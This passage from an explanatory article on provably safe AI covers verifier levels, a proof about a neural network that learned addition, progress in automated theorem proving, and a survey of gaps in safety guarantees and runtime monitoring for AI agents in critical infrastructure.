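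Because people are especially hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them. For example, if there is a limit on how fast people move, a designer could prove that a robot arm stops in time wherever a worker walks. The method achieves little for a chatbot, because almost no useful advice is provably harmless if the set includes everything a reader might do with it.

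### How far the work has come

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where people can read and check the proof themselves. They consider level 8 or higher necessary for strong guarantees. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and in 2024 they wrote that AI safety practice relied mainly on evaluations of this general kind.

The proofs for the tank and for Simplex systems reach the upper levels because the limits are narrow and the models are simple. Proofs about the internal workings of AI systems are much less advanced. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method and rewrote it as an ordinary program, which the researchers then proved correct for all numbers, not just those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example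 and announces a wider set of tasks. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike most of what people ask a language model to do.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to close much of the gap by writing and proving code automatically. They cited a 2022 system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in one large database, up from 56.5% for a 2020 system. Better theorem provers would reduce the work needed for a proof, and could make it practical to verify much larger interlocks and decision modules. Engineers would still need another way to determine whether the gauge responds to heat and whether the list of harms is complete.

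The remaining gaps are more basic in critical infrastructure. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. The survey found that all four fields lacked safety guarantees that hold when conditions change or someone attacks the system, and that engineers had done little to combine formal verification with monitoring during operation. Without such monitoring, a plant owner may not notice when the assumptions behind a proof stop holding.
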